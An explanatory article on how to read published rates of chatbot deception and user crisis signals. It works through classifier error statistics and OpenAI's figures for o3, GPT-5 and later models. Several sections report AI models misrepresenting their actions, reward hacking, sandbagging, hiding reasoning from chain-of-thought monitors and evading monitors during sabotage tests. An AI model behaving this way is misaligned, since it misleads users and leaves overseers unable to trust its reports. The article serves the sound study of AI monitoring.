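# Published rates of deception, harm and crisis in AI chatbot traffic, and how to read them

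## What a published rate consists of

Companies that run AI chatbots now publish figures for how often, in ordinary use, a model misleads a user, how often it produces content that its developer forbids, and how often people write to it in a crisis. The figures are mostly small percentages. Automated classifiers do most of the counting because there are too many conversations for staff to read, so each figure depends on both the traffic and the classifier.

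Two figures from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show the range of published rates. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the GPT-5 models, reports that an automated monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

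The deception figure describes the model's behavior, while the suicide figure describes users. The suicide figure would be 0.15% whether ChatGPT answered those people well or badly, and it doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT improved or worsened anyone's state. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse because OpenAI lists the share of users in distress and the reduction in the model's poor responses in the same set of bullet points.

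### From conversations to a percentage

A published rate depends first on which traffic the researchers choose. Production traffic means the conversations or tasks that real users carry out with a released model, as opposed to tests, and no published rate covers all of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, software using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. Its rates best describe the conversations that remain.

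A rate also depends on whether it counts users, conversations, messages, responses or individual claims. In OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% smaller, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 78% smaller. When a rate counts users, one flagged message is usually enough to include someone, so the chance of a mistake grows with each message they send. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, independently each time, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of being counted by mistake that week.

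The developer also has to define the category, usually in a written taxonomy of what counts and what does not. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Under that definition, a wrong answer that matches wrong reasoning is an error and does not count toward the deception rate.

A classifier, usually another language model with written instructions, applies the definition to each unit. People call it a grader when it scores responses and a monitor when it reads the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking. Their graders labeled only the last response in each conversation, and for misconduct such as inventing search results, they also had access to the graded model's reasoning.

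After that, people should check a sample by hand. OpenAI had humans independently judge the same claims as its factual-error grader, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. That may well be right, but it shows that human labels are also measurements with errors.

A published rate can be the raw share that the classifier flagged or a corrected estimate, and the wording does not always make clear which. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are outputs of a fixed procedure that "may be imperfect". OpenAI calls its crisis figures estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior change.

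### Three kinds of "production" number

The word "production" appears on numbers that come from very different sets of conversations.

A live measurement applies the classifier to what a released model wrote to users. An estimate from replayed conversations is made before release. The developer takes recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next response, and grades that response. A hard-case score comes from a test set of production conversations that the developer selected because earlier models had handled them badly.

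These are easy to confuse because their labels are so similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a table headed "Production Benchmarks with Challenging Prompts", which gives hard-case scores, and a section headed "Production Benchmarks with Representative Prompts", which gives estimates from replayed traffic. Williams and colleagues tracked GPT-5.4's unsafe responses about self-harm in all three ways, and the results differ widely.

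| Kind of number | Conversations behind it | Unsafe self-harm responses by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Live measurement | ChatGPT traffic after release, March 2026 | 3.7 per 100,000 |
| Replayed conversations | Openings from GPT-5.2 traffic, new response by GPT-5.4 | 5.5 per 100,000 |
| Hard cases | Production prompts on which models had failed | 1.3%, or 1,300 per 100,000 |

Quoting the hard-case score as the rate in ordinary use would overstate the measured rate by a factor of about 350. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The prompts are meant to show progress where ordinary traffic contains too few failures to compare, but the size of an improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the hard-case failure rate on self-harm fell by nearly three quarters, from 4.7% to 1.3%, while the live rate fell by about a quarter,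 from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000.

Replayed conversations come much closer to live traffic. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical estimate was still too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the company does not expect the method to measure behavior rarer than one message in 200,000. The 2.1% deception figure, for a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, could come from either live use or replay, because OpenAI describes the conversations only as representative of real production data.

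### Classifier error

Even when the traffic, the unit and the category are all settled, the published percentage can still differ from the true rate, because the classifier flags some units it should have passed and passes some it should have flagged. Five terms are enough to describe the result.

- *Prevalence* is the true share of units that have the property of interest.
- The *flagged rate* is the share of units that the classifier marks.
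- *Recall* is the share of units with the property that the classifier flags. Medical writers call it sensitivity.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of units without the property that the classifier flags all the same. It equals one minus what medical writers call specificity.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged units that really have the property. The medical term is positive predictive value.

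Every flag falls either on a unit that has the property or on one that lacks it, so the flagged rate is a sum of two parts:

flagged rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving this for prevalence gives a way back from the published number to the true one:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call the second formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen, who set it out for screening tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of pregnant participants in East Africa, where 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3%, were positive. An earlier validation study had put the test's recall at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The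 standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, and most of it comes from the validation study, which included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

The same arithmetic applies when the test is a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share a grader reports is too high when the property is rare and too low when it is common. The two errors cancel out when false positives and misses are equal in number. For a grader with 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate, this happens at a true share of 75%, and the raw share is too high whenever the true share is lower.

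The correction fails if the classifier flags units with and without the property equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information. As the gap between recall and false positive rate shrinks, the corrected figure becomes unstable and its uncertainty can grow sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The formula can also return a negative prevalence when the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the population.

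When a property is rare, a classifier's false positive rate cannot be much higher than the rate at which it flags responses, even if nothing else about the classifier is known. For example, a grader that flags 3.7 in every 100,000 responses wrongly flags at most about 3.7 in every 100,000 harmless ones. But the share of its flags that are wrong could still be anywhere from none to all.

A second route to prevalence does without the false positive rate:

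prevalence = flagged rate × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged rate by the classifier's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing the result by its recall adds the cases it missed. If a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 responses, with 80% precision and 50% recall, then 800 of the flags are real and another 800 real cases went unflagged. The flagged rate is 1%, but the true prevalence is 1.6%. A flagged rate can therefore be too low or too high, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing the precision and recall.

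### A disease that affects one person in 10,000

In a footnote, OpenAI uses an analogy with medical screening to explain why its crisis figures are hard to measure. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The footnote gives no error rates, but a test with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, for example, would flag about 100 healthy people for every sick person it flagged.

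Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct, so precision is just under 1%. The flagged rate is 1.01%, about a hundred times the true prevalence of 0.01%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the right prevalence here only because the illustration fixes the false positive rate at exactly 1%. If a validation study had estimated that rate at 0.9%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.11%, eleven times the true value. An estimate of 1.1% would make the corrected prevalence negative. To estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point at 95% confidence, the study would need around 38,000 healthy people. For properties this rare, it is far better to use a classifier that seldom raises false alarms than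 to correct the rate afterwards. With recall still at 99%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half the flags were correct.

A developer can reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier flags anything, but the classifier will then miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this tradeoff and accepts some false positives to maintain useful recall.

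### Precision on one dataset and on another

The low precision in the disease example comes from the rarity of the disease as much as from the test. Here is the same test, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, in populations where the disease is more or less common:

| True prevalence | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 50% |
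| 0.1% | 1.10% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 1% |

Developers often validate a classifier on a dataset built for the purpose, with many examples of what they want to detect. Lee and colleagues expect that the mix of true labels in human-labeled sets can differ from the mix in real use, because people build these sets to study how a grader errs. A classifier with 99% precision on a set where half the examples have the property could have 1% precision in deployment, if the property is much rarer there. To interpret a published precision, the reader needs to know how common the property was in the data used to measure it.

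Recall and false positive rate carry over better from one dataset to another because each describes how the classifier handles one type of unit, regardless of how many there are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats their medical equivalents as stable "for all intents and purposes". Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on these two rates stays unbiased when prevalence changes, provided the grader treats units with the same true label the same way in both datasets.

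That condition does not always hold. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes how a test developed among hospital patients already suspected of having a disease will typically show lower sensitivity (recall) and higher specificity when general practitioners use it for screening. Something similar seems likely with chatbots. Ordinary traffic includes many requests, such as recipes and translations, that a monitor is unlikely to flag as deception, so the false positive rate may be lower than on a validation set of tricky cases. Real cases of deception may also be subtler than those in the validation set, which would lower recall.

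The direct way to estimate precision is to have people read a sample of flagged units from the production traffic itself. A few hundred would give a usable estimate. Recall takes much more work to estimate, because the missed cases are among the unflagged units. If the disease test caught only half of the 100 sick people in a million, the other 50 would be scattered among some 990,000 negative results, and someone checking those at random would go through about 20,000, on average, for each missed case.

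## Deception flagged in the reasoning of o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 as the successor to o3. For the system card, OpenAI ran a monitor over responses from o3 and a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking in "a large set of conversations representative of real production data". The monitor checked each model's chain of thought and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. According to *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, no developer of leading models had previously said explicitly that it monitors its models' reasoning for deception in real use.

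Both figures are shares of responses, and most users receive many responses. At 2.1%, someone who receives 50 has about a 65% chance of getting at least one that the monitor would flag, if flags are independent. They probably aren't, because deception is more common in some kinds of task than in others. People who often do those tasks would get far more of it than the average suggests.

### What the monitor counted

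The monitor looked for responses that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI traces some of these responses to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers a grader scores well. A fallible grader can give a confident answer a high reward even when the reasoning behind it was uncertain. o3 sometimes claimed actions it had not taken, said it had finished tasks when it had not, or made up prior experiences.

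Milder things count too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the later GPT-5.2 models, lists some of the categories that its monitors look for:

- lying about which tools the model ran or what they returned
- fabricating facts or citations
- giving a final answer that is more confident than the reasoning
- reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended)
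- claiming to work in the background when no work is going on

OpenAI acknowledges that its totals for o3 and gpt-5-thinking combine relatively minor types of deception with more concerning ones, so 2.1% is not a rate of serious lies. Leaving a doubt out of an answer, for example, is much less serious than inventing a test result.

OpenAI then sorted the deception into types in a second classification step. gpt-5-thinking had a lower rate than o3 in every category except one, in which the model left out citations that its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) required. In many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. Omitting a citation probably isn't deception under OpenAI's own definition, since the model hasn't necessarily misrepresented its reasoning or actions. Removing the category would lower both totals and widen the gap between the models, because gpt-5-thinking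 had more of these cases.

### Whether the 81% and 84% apply to ordinary traffic

OpenAI validated the monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

About one in five of the monitor's flags is wrong, but the monitor also catches only 84% of deceptive responses. If both rates held in ordinary traffic, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the 2.1% figure for gpt-5-thinking would be close to the true rate. Out of 1,000 of its responses, the monitor flags 21, and about 17 of those flags would be correct. Those 17 would be 84% of roughly 20 deceptive responses, so the true rate would be about 2.0%. The same calculation gives about 4.6% for o3.

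AEI reads the percentages as the monitor's accuracy on all the cases that occur. But precision depends on how common deception is in the dataset, and OpenAI has not disclosed that figure.

If 100 of 200 conversations were deceptive, the monitor, with 84% recall, would flag 84 of them. For 81% of its flags to be correct, it would also have to flag about 20 of the 100 honest conversations, a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, it would flag at least a fifth of all responses in ordinary traffic, but it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

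So either deceptive conversations were much scarcer in the dataset than half, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones. The arithmetic gives a limit for scarcity. If d is the deceptive share of the dataset, then

false positive rate = 0.84 × (0.19 / 0.81) × d / (1 − d)

The flagged rate in traffic limits the false positive rate there to about 2.1%. If the honest conversations in the dataset were no harder to classify than ordinary ones, the same limit applies to them, and d can be at most about 10%. People who build a dataset to measure recall usually want a larger share of deceptive examples than that, so harder honest cases seem the likelier explanation, perhaps combined with some scarcity of deceptive ones.

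If that's right, the 81% is a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic, which could be higher or lower. For example, about 91% of the monitor's flags on gpt-5-thinking would be correct if it wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary honest responses, but only about 53% would be if it wrongly flags 1%.

Recall is safer to carry over, though still uncertain. If recall is 84%, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking could be anywhere from near zero, if nearly every flag is a false alarm, to 2.5%, if every flag is correct. By the same calculation, o3's flagged rate alone is consistent with a true rate anywhere from near zero to 5.7%.

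The lower ends of these ranges are arithmetically possible but not very plausible, because o3 was already known for making false claims about its own actions. A hand-checked sample of flagged traffic would narrow the ranges, but OpenAI's validation result comes from the internal dataset, and the company does not say who labeled that dataset or how.

The academic paper *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) publishes the instructions for its deception monitor, which runs on the small model GPT-5-Nano. The monitor receives the question, a reference answer, the full reasoning and the final answer, with the model's stated confidence removed. It does not flag a model that considers deceiving and then rejects the idea. It must return "none" when the evidence is unclear, which favors precision over recall. A reader who knows such rules can guess whether a rate is likely to be too high or too low, even before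 seeing any validation. The monitor would be hard to apply to ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because real questions seldom come with a reference answer.

### The gap between the models

The difference between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is much firmer than either rate. If the monitor has the same recall and the same false positive rate on both models, false alarms add nearly the same amount to each flagged rate, and subtracting one rate from the other removes most of them:

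true gap = (4.8% − 2.1%) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here are the results with recall at 84%:

| False positive rate in traffic | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Gap in percentage points | Correct flags, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.2 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 77% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.3 | 53% |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 29% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 5% |

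gpt-5-thinking's rate varies by a factor of more than 20, while the gap hardly moves. It is at least 3.2 points. Someone who does not trust the 84% can still say that the gap is at least 2.7 points, because recall cannot be higher than 100%, and a lower recall makes the gap larger. At 50% recall it would be at least 5.4 points.

The ratio between the two models' rates is less certain. If the monitor errs equally on both, o3's true rate is at least 2.3 times gpt-5-thinking's, and false alarms can only make the true ratio larger. Under that condition, "less than half as often" is a fair description.

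If the monitor has the same error rates on both models, its precision cannot be 81% for both. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 80% of o3's flags are correct but only 53% of gpt-5-thinking's, because gpt-5-thinking has fewer real cases. The simple correction to 4.6% and 2.0% applies 81% precision to both models, so it assumes that the monitor raises false alarms more than twice as often on o3.

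Sampling error is unlikely to matter much. OpenAI says only that the set of responses was large, but even with 1,000 independent responses per model, the 95% margin of error on the 2.7-point difference in flagged rates would be about 1.6 points.

The assumption of equal errors could be wrong. The monitor might miss more deception in one model because that model's reasoning is shorter, vaguer or less complete. If there were no false alarms and recall on o3 were 84%, recall on gpt-5-thinking would have to be only 37% for the two models to deceive equally often. The monitor might also raise more false alarms on o3, for instance because o3 expresses its doubts in words that look suspicious. To explain the whole gap, the false positive rate would have to be about 2.7 points higher on o3. Smaller differences of either kind are quite possible, and they would change the size of the gap without removing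 it.

A difference in the requests, like a difference in the monitor, would affect the gap between the two models' rates. OpenAI doesn't specify in its description whether both models answered the same requests. If o3's conversations included more coding or web research, where models have more chances to misreport what they did, part of the gap would be due to the tasks.

Even a reliable difference between the rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI credits its training interventions, which may well be the main reason, but the two models differ in many other ways. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, trained with and without those interventions.

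### Ordinary requests and impossible tasks

For these interventions, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools, made them return errors, or removed something important from the request, such as the image a question was about.

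The system card also reports how often the models deceived on tests of this kind. These percentages are much higher than the rates in traffic.

| Setting | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Conversations representative of production (flagged) | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

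The 17% is the share of responses that are deceptive when the task gives the model a strong occasion to deceive, so it would be wrong to quote it for all coding answers. Most ordinary requests are feasible, so they offer fewer such occasions. If one response in ten came from a task on which o3 deceived 47% of the time, those responses alone would produce an overall rate of 4.7%, nearly the whole rate that the monitor flagged.

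The improvement is also larger on the tests than in traffic, as one would expect if the training worked best on situations like those in the training tasks. The change was modest on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are unanswerable or badly posed. GPT-5 recognized 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3.

Test rates and traffic rates can move in opposite directions. OpenAI reports that deception in traffic fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, while deception on impossible coding tasks rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. When an image was missing and the prompt set strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI found that the model prioritized following the format over admitting that it had no image. OpenAI considers some of the coding cases arguably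 benign, because the model tried to build a missing codebase from scratch and did not falsely claim success.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, also supplied results for the GPT-5 card. Across 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples, gpt-5-thinking took deceptive actions in about 4% of trajectories (complete runs of a task), compared with 8% for o3. Apollo designed its scenarios to elicit deception, and OpenAI warns that the rates are not expected to reflect normal use. They are therefore not comparable to the 2.1% and 4.8% from traffic, although the figures look similar.

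A test rate like this depends heavily on the scenario. In one evaluation, Apollo Research pressured the model to falsify a log, for example to keep an aircraft in service. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when Apollo reworded a sentence or two of the instructions to state the goal more strongly, such as by telling the model that nothing else mattered.

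Test rates are also hard to interpret because gpt-5-thinking may behave somewhat better when it recognizes a test. It often reasons about being in one, and OpenAI reports that such reasoning was less common in the runs where the model acted covertly. This correlation doesn't prove that recognizing a test changes the model's behavior. Monitoring ordinary conversations avoids much of this problem because they aren't staged.

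### Deception that the monitor cannot detect

A chain-of-thought monitor can only check models that produce a chain of thought. The 2.1% covers only gpt-5-thinking, so it is not the rate for ChatGPT as a whole. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT's router sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI says that models without reasoning may have similar problems with deception, which are much harder to study without a record of the reasoning. A developer could still catch some false claims by comparing a response with the log of the tools the model used, but it would need that record to catch a model that states as certain something it had treated as a guess in its reasoning.

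The monitor can also fail on a reasoning model if the written reasoning leaves out what matters. AEI cites experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers gave models hints, some of which encouraged cheating. The models frequently used the hints to change their answers without mentioning them in their reasoning, and sometimes made up a justification. In such a transcript, the reasoning and the answer would look consistent to a monitor.

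However, OpenAI reports that when gpt-5-thinking acted covertly in Apollo's tests, it showed deceptive reasoning beforehand. This suggests that a monitor can catch deception by reading a model's reasoning, but those scenarios required planning over several steps. Planning to falsify a log calls for more written reasoning than making a passing overstatement in a chat.

Hidden deception also affects how to read the 84%. If OpenAI's labelers decided which conversations were deceptive mainly by reading the reasoning, the dataset would contain few cases that the reasoning concealed, and 84% would be the recall for visible deception only. The upper limit of 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking would also cover only visible deception. If the monitor caught 84% of the visible cases, but half of all deception left no trace in the reasoning, its recall for all deception would be 42%, and the upper limit would double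 to 5.0%. There is no direct evidence for a share as high as half, but the published validation can't rule it out.

### Later evidence on readable reasoning

OpenAI has since tried to measure monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. On April 24, 2026, it added a section on monitorability to the GPT-5 card, using the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). The tests consist of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In one type, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. The score combines recall with the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged.

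Monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those given only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor than shorter reasoning, consistent with Guan and colleagues' findings. On average, GPT-5 Thinking was easier to monitor than o3.

This makes it less likely that gpt-5-thinking's lower flagged rate comes from less readable reasoning. The higher combined score could mean that the monitor caught a larger share of deception in gpt-5-thinking than in o3, in which case the true gap is wider than the table above suggests. But it could also mean that the monitor raised fewer false alarms on gpt-5-thinking, which would make the true gap narrower. The tests also differ from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and their monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, which may not be what OpenAI used in August 2025.

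GPT-5.2 Thinking had somewhat lower monitorability than GPT-5 Thinking, according to a section OpenAI added to the GPT-5.2 card on the same day. One cause was a large drop in recall on tests of sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. OpenAI inspected the missed cases, and they appeared to be genuine misses. In some, the model wrote that it should not use a hint but became more likely to choose a wrong answer, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

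That complicates the comparison between GPT-5.2 Thinking's 1.6% and gpt-5-thinking's 2.1%. If there were no false alarms and both models deceived equally often, a fall in recall from 84% to 64% would produce the whole difference. Such a fall is hypothetical, and OpenAI did not measure one in ordinary traffic. But a difference of half a percentage point is small enough for a change in monitorability to matter, while a moderate change could not explain the gap between o3's 4.8% and gpt-5-thinking's 2.1%.

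These scores can drop without the reasoning becoming less readable. GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored somewhat below GPT-5 Thinking, partly because of a test for scheming in which the monitor and the grader of the final answers used different standards. In some cases, the monitor flagged generally suspicious behavior that was not the failure the grader was meant to detect. In others, the model misbehaved and later admitted it, which the grader counted as misconduct but the monitor did not. OpenAI concluded that this mismatch probably explained much of the decline, and dropped the test from future cards until it has a better version. Similar disagreement could affect the 81% and 84%, since both depend on who or what decided which conversations were truly deceptive.

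OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. A model that cannot keep a given word out of its chain of thought is probably also bad at keeping a plan out of it. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking had low controllability, similar to o3, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

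OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When pushed to evade monitoring in tests, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

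The Astra system card describes the change more strongly, as a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers believe the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. She notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to report such changes in a 2025 paper he co-wrote.

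Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes. They studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well models control their written reasoning, treating both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer that repeats the 2025 measurement on such a model would need to estimate recall again, using cases of deception found by some means other than reading the reasoning.

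## Signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. It had not released such figures before, according to Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025). The estimates give a rate for users and a rate for messages in each of three categories.

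| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide rates use different definitions. The message rate is broader because it includes suicidal ideation, which means thinking about suicide with or without a plan. Someone who hints that they would rather not be alive could add to the 0.05% of messages without being counted in the 0.15% of users. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who meet the broader definition, but that share would almost certainly be higher than 0.15%.

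The boundary of the psychosis category is also unclear, because OpenAI does not say how severe a signal must be to count as a possible emergency. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, but also less severe signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI gives no separate rate for depression because, it says, its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form.

The three user rates add up to 0.37%, but OpenAI notes that some people show more than one of the signs, for example both self-harm and emotional reliance. The share of users with at least one sign could therefore be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%, depending on how much the categories overlap.

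### How a user rate relates to a message rate

The user rates are several times higher than the message rates because one person sends many messages, most of them about other things. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by economists at OpenAI and two universities, report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 26 messages each. With this average, the two rates give the number of flagged messages per flagged user:

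flagged messages per flagged user = message rate × messages per user / user rate

For psychosis or mania, this comes to 0.01% × 26 / 0.07%, or about 3.7 messages a week. OpenAI rounded the 0.01% to one significant digit, so the true average could be between 1.7 and 6. The formula gives about five messages a week for emotional attachment. It doesn't work for suicide because some of the flagged messages come from people outside the 0.15%.

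If every flagged message about psychosis or mania had come from a different person, 0.26% of users would have been flagged. The reported rate is about a quarter of that, so flagged users must have sent about four such messages each on average. Repeated flags are to be expected from people in real crises, who tend to write about them more than once, but also from a novelist whose drafts the classifier mistakes for the novelist's own state of mind.

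### Small errors per message, large errors per user

OpenAI published no error rates for the classifiers behind these figures. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, gives only scores for the model's replies on deliberately difficult tests. The error rates below are therefore illustrative.

If the psychosis classifier wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless messages (0.002%), and a single flagged message were enough to count a user, it would wrongly count about 0.05% of users each week at 26 messages per user. That is close to the published figure of 0.07%.

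The same classifier would look quite accurate to someone who checked only the messages it flagged. Among 100,000 users, who send 2.6 million messages a week, OpenAI's message rate implies 260 flags. About 52 of these would be false alarms, so 80% would be correct. But the false alarms would fall on about 52 different people, and OpenAI's user rate implies only 70 flagged people in total. The 208 correct flags would belong to the other 18, about 12 messages each, so only about a quarter of the flagged users would show signs of psychosis or mania.

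Requiring two flagged messages before counting a user would remove nearly all errors of this kind if the errors were independent. At the same error rate, fewer than one user in a million would be wrongly flagged twice in a week. But errors probably repeat, since a student researching mania or someone worried about a brother could send a dozen messages that the classifier wrongly flags for the same reason. OpenAI doesn't say how many flagged messages it takes to count a user.

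It also doesn't say how much of the conversation the classifier reads. Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifiers, which sort messages by topic and purpose, the ten preceding messages as context, because a message such as "10 more" means little alone. "I'll do it tonight" is also unclear alone, and earlier messages could show whether it refers to suicide or to a household chore.

OpenAI may instead have classified each user's activity as a whole. Suppose a user-level test has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, the test would correctly flag 630 of the 700 affected users in every million and wrongly flag 999 of the other 999,300. Only 39% of its flags would be correct, for the same reason as in the rare-disease example. At a prevalence of 0.15%, 57% of its flags would be correct.

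That test would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share. If OpenAI's 0.07% is the raw share that a classifier flagged, the false positive rate was at most about 0.07%. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.03%, for example, the true rate would be about 0.044%. If the 0.07% is instead an estimate corrected for classification errors, the classifier could have been as error-prone as the test in the illustration. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the figure.

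A classifier that flags only clear signs could also miss many cases, because people in a psychotic episode may describe their beliefs calmly and people planning suicide may avoid explicit words. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers.

### From percentages to 560,000 and 1.2 million people

Most news reports turned the percentages into numbers of people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied that figure by 0.07% to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis, and by 0.15% to get 1.2 million with possible signs of suicidal intent. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, from the Australian news service The Daily Aus, gives the same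 numbers.

The multiplication is correct, but the results look more exact than they are. Because of rounding alone, 0.07% of 800 million users could be anything from 520,000 to 600,000. Chatterji and colleagues also expect the count of users to be somewhat higher than the number of people, since one person may have accounts under two email addresses or use ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in.

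A further assumption is that the rate applies to all 800 million users. In their study of topics, Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and people who gave their age as under 18. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made similar exclusions for the crisis figures. If it left out minors, multiplying by the full total would apply an adult rate to teenagers, who in surveys report suicidal planning much more often than adults do.

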